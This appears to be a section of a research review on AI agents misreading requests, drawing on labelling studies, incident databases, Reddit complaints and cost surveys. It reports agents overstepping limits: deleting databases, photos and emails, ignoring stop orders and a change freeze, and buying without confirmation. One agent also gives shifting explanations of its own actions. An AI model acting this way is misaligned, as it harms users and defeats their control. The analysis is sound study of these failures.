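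Potts and Sudhof compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with each other and had no human labels to test them against. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models judged whether and how a conversation had failed, kappa was 0.62 if they read the transcripts and 0.84 if they read only a summary of tags that three models had already attached to each conversation.

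Potts and Sudhof used the second method for their results, but two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. Agreement was poor for the tags most relevant to misreading, with a kappa of 0.20 for silent assumptions and 0.21 for going ahead without clarifying, so the declines in those tags for newer models are tentative.

Tang and colleagues tested their labels most thoroughly. Two experts read 200 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. In a separate sample of 100, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time on what had gone wrong, but only 72% on the cause. The experts had initially agreed on the cause in 65% of cases. The estimate that misreading figured in about a quarter of the episodes is therefore fairly reliable, but the estimate that underspecified instructions led to 12% of them is much less reliable.

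To label pushback, Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, because each label required reading the whole session up to that point and a larger model would have cost far more. It correctly distinguished pushback from other messages in 79 of 100 test cases. If it was equally likely to mislabel pushback and other messages, the true pushback rate would be about 43% rather than the measured 45.7%. The true rate would be about 25% if all its mistakes were false alarms, and about 67% if they were all missed cases.

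Labelling errors distort counts of rare events more than counts of common ones. If developers pushed back after only 10% of prompts, a model that was right 79% of the time on messages both with and without pushback would flag pushback after 27% of prompts, and most of those flags would be false alarms.

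## Incidents, user reports and surveys of cost

A transcript ends when the user stops typing, and much of the harm from a misread request comes later. If the manager's assistant sends the client a rough draft, the log shows an email that went out without trouble, but not the awkward phone call or the hour spent on an apology. To learn about such harm, researchers depend on news stories, complaints and surveys in which people report what went wrong.

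### Two collections of failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, identified 12 kinds of failure in 695 incidents from two public databases, which draw mainly on press reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. The incidents range from chatbots that posed as therapists to agents that deleted databases, and one incident could involve several kinds of failure. The most common, found in 261 incidents (38%), was "boundary violation", in which a system did more than the user understood they had asked for, or accessed things they didn't know it could access.

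The 12 categories mostly describe what people could understand, stop or undo, not why the system acted as it did, and none is specifically for misunderstood requests, so that figure isn't a count of misreadings. In one boundary violation, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Another probably was a misreading. An Asian student at MIT asked Playground AI, an image generator, to make her headshot look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. She didn't say what to change, and the model may have defaulted to the kind of face most common in the professional portraits in its training data.

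Wang and colleagues write that in many of the incidents the agent misread an ordinary request, but they give no number and cite only one example. In it, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the agent deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, which Davidov later recovered with help from Apple. According to the agent's explanation, quoted by Futurism, its script had run a delete command on a folder it took to be empty. If so, the agent understood the request but was wrong about the folder, and a more precise request might not have prevented the deletion.

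Other labels are just as loose. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent's own account is that it guessed, acted without permission and ran a command it hadn't understood. Neither account suggests that the task was unclear. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but the hosting company told Live Science that it had restored the data.

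The second collection consists of complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. It found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 categories, seven of which are in the table.

| What the user reported | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
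| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| It widened the task without permission | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It planned something the user hadn't expected | 1.8% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Again, misreading has no separate category. Misread requests seem most likely to appear under widened tasks, missing confirmations and unexpected plans, which together make up 13.5% of the reports. But in some of these reports the agent will have understood the limits of the task and ignored them, and other categories may also include misreadings.

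### What selection does to the counts

These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks. A failure gets into the data only if the user notices it and then takes the trouble to write about it:

$$\text{reports} = \text{failures} \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{noticed})$$

There were 276 reports of agents acting without a needed confirmation and 81 of agents asking needlessly, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Suppose users report one in 20 failures to ask but only one in 100 needless questions, because a needless question is merely annoying. The reports would then represent 5,520 failures to ask and 8,100 needless questions, making needless questions the more common problem.

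Those posting rates are invented, but Mittal and colleagues found signs that the real ones differ. They showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users of AI agents, who rated the seriousness of needless asking at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, among the lowest scores for any failure. The users rated acting without confirmation as more serious but expected it to be hard to notice. Reddit may therefore undercount both, because users may not bother to post about needless asking and may not notice when an agent acts without confirmation.

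The same users also said which of the failures they had experienced themselves. Ranking the 23 categories by these answers gave almost no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so chance could explain part of the mismatch. Before seeing any descriptions, only half of the users could describe a specific failure, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it.

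Incident databases are even more selective, because they usually record an incident only after somebody has published a story about it. The overlap between the two databases gives a rough idea of how much they miss. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. The first database therefore held 37.5% of the incidents in the second. If it held the same share of all such incidents, there would be about 53, of which the two databases together have 30. The true total is probably higher, because both databases are likely to include the most publicised stories. Even that total would leave out mistakes that people fixed quietly or never noticed.

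### An email agent and a lost instruction

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison 2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway and kept going after three orders to stop, so Yue had to run to her computer to end it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while Wang and colleagues say more than 200 were lost.

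Yue says the inbox was too big for the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier part of the conversation and her instruction was lost. Fortune (2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which is consistent with her explanation.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, reports that Yue later asked the agent if it recalled her order to wait for approval, and it answered that it did and had broken the rule. The instruction may never have been lost, but her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer without any record of the original. Her request was clear either way, so better wording probably wouldn't have protected the emails, but withholding permission to delete would have.

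Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, contrasts Yue's request with that of Lemkin, an investor who asked Replit's coding agent to build a database without formally specifying the outcome. The agent deleted 1,206 records about executives. The building task was open to interpretation, but the deletion also broke a clear instruction, because Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes.

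### Two orders of eggs

In November 2026 Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received 72 eggs. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, the agent had ordered four cartons of 18 and could find no note explaining why. It suggested it had misread the line for eggs, but Smith pointed out that the list had no such line. The agent then said it had added them for no reason.

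Smith called it a hallucination, which is plausible, but the agent could also have mistaken another item in the photo for eggs. The published exchange doesn't show which happened, and the agent's explanations are poor evidence because it changed them as soon as Smith objected. The list doesn't seem to have been ambiguous about eggs, since it didn't mention them.

An earlier purchase is a better example of misreading. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. According to his account, reprinted in the NZ Herald, he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. When one shop required a minimum order of $20, he told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched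 to another service and bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, tip and fees, while he was away from his computer.

Fowler wanted a price, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* also records that he asked for a comparison and authorised no purchase. That is the natural meaning of "find", but people also provide a delivery address, a login and permission to fill a basket when they want to place an order, so Operator may well have taken the request that way. OpenAI's response partly supports this explanation, since the company promised better detection of ambiguous scenarios in which the model should ask for input.

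The misreading cost $31.43 only because Operator also failed to get confirmation, which OpenAI required before any purchase, however Operator understood the request. If Fowler's time was worth $30 an hour, a ten-second confirmation would have cost about 8 cents. Asking would be worthwhile even if only one such purchase in 370 was unwanted. Operator made a separate mistake in choosing eggs that cost more than twice as much as the $5.99 eggs it had already found, although the cheaper eggs were subject to the minimum order.

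### A file for comparison

The most expensive case with a plausible misreading happened on 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses for data engineers, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a record, called a state file, of everything it manages. Grigorev had left his on an old laptop, so Terraform had no record of what already existed and started to build duplicates.

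He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled also telling the agent not to touch production, the live system his students used. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it, so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the file into the working folder, where it replaced the current record. Terraform's list of things to delete now included the live system. The agent proposed deleting everything on the list with one command, and Grigorev, who hadn't noticed the switch, let it go ahead.

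The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy, and the site was back after about 24 hours. Grigorev lost no data in the end, but he spent part of the night and the next day on the recovery and had to upgrade to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Grigorev doesn't give the exact words he used about the file in his accounts. If he only told the agent to use it, the agent could have taken that to mean either comparing it or installing it, and adding "for reference only, don't unpack it here" might have prevented the loss. But this was one cause among several. Claude had advised him to keep the new project separate from the old one, and he had refused because he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for letting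 the agent run such commands at all. It would be wrong to attribute all of the damage to a misreading, and there is no obvious way to divide it among the causes.

### Surveys of lost time and money

Surveys cover far more people than these cases, but they are mostly about AI errors in general. The best known concerns "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help with the task. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees for BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab, and reported the results in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025). Forty percent had received workslop in the previous month, and these employees estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000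 employees.

The respondents were judging work that colleagues had sent them, and they had to guess whether AI had produced it. They usually couldn't know whether the colleague had typed a vague request, received a bad answer to a good one, or sent the result without reading it. BetterUp benefits from attention to the problem because it sells services to employers who want their staff to work better.

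Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 Developer Survey. Of those who answered a question about their frustrations with AI tools, 66% chose solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% chose the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code. An "almost right" solution could be a working page with endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages, or a page with the right design and a bug. The survey counts people who have had the problem, so it can't show how often a request leads to it. Stack Overflow also competes with AI assistants for programmers' questions.

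Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, cites an August 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. In the survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed positively to their company's earnings. Misread requests may explain some of the difference, but so may subscription costs or saved time that didn't lead to extra output. Voloshin, whose company sells AI integration, argues that businesses give agents vague orders and too much access. One of his examples, which he acknowledges is hypothetical, is a jeweller whose agent promises large retailers more than the business can make.

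Tang and colleagues separated misreadings from other errors in coding sessions and found that, across all episodes, developers usually lost only effort and trust. Neither those categories nor severity ratings show how many hours developers lost. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, yet rated the failure only slightly serious.

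The CollabLLM trial comes closest to measuring how much time people lose to misreadings. People finished writing tasks 10.4% faster with an assistant trained to take account of the whole conversation. Fewer misreadings probably contributed, but the training also changed the assistant's behaviour in other ways.

### A hypothetical calculation

None of these studies measured everything needed to work out what misreadings cost, so the numbers below are invented. Let $r$ be the share of requests that the model misreads, $s$ the share of those misreadings that the user notices late, after the work is done, and $t$ the average number of minutes it then takes to redo the work. The loss per 1,000 requests is

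$$\text{minutes lost} = 1000 \times r \times s \times t$$

With $r = 3\%$, $s = 40\%$ and $t = 30$, there are 12 late discoveries, which waste 360 minutes. At $40 an hour, that is $240, or 24 cents per request. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at these values.

| Input | Low value | Minutes lost | High value | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests misread | 1% | 120 | 9% | 1,080 |
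| Share of misreadings noticed late | 20% | 180 | 80% | 720 |
| Minutes to redo the work | 5 | 60 | 480 | 5,760 |

Because the formula multiplies the inputs, doubling any of them doubles the loss. The time to redo the work affects the result most here only because it has the widest range, from five minutes to an eight-hour day. A range that wide seems realistic, since a short email takes a few minutes to correct and Grigorev's database took about 24 hours to restore.

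Rare, severe cases can also raise the average considerably. If one late discovery in 200 takes 40 hours to repair and the rest take 30 minutes, the average rises from 30 minutes to about 42, and the loss rises from 360 minutes to about 502. A survey of a few hundred misreadings might include one such case or none, and the two outcomes would give quite different estimates.

Halving any of the three inputs saves 180 minutes per 1,000 requests. Backups and undo buttons reduce the time needed to redo work, and showing users a plan to check beforehand reduces the share of misreadings noticed late. Clarifying questions reduce the misreading rate, but if each takes the user 2 minutes, asking 90 per 1,000 requests would take up all 180 minutes saved.

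The formula leaves out the other 18 misreadings. If users noticed them all immediately and spent 2 minutes correcting each one, the corrections would add 36 minutes. Some users won't notice, so nobody will redo the work and the calculation will include no loss, even if the client has made a decision based on Monday's draft.
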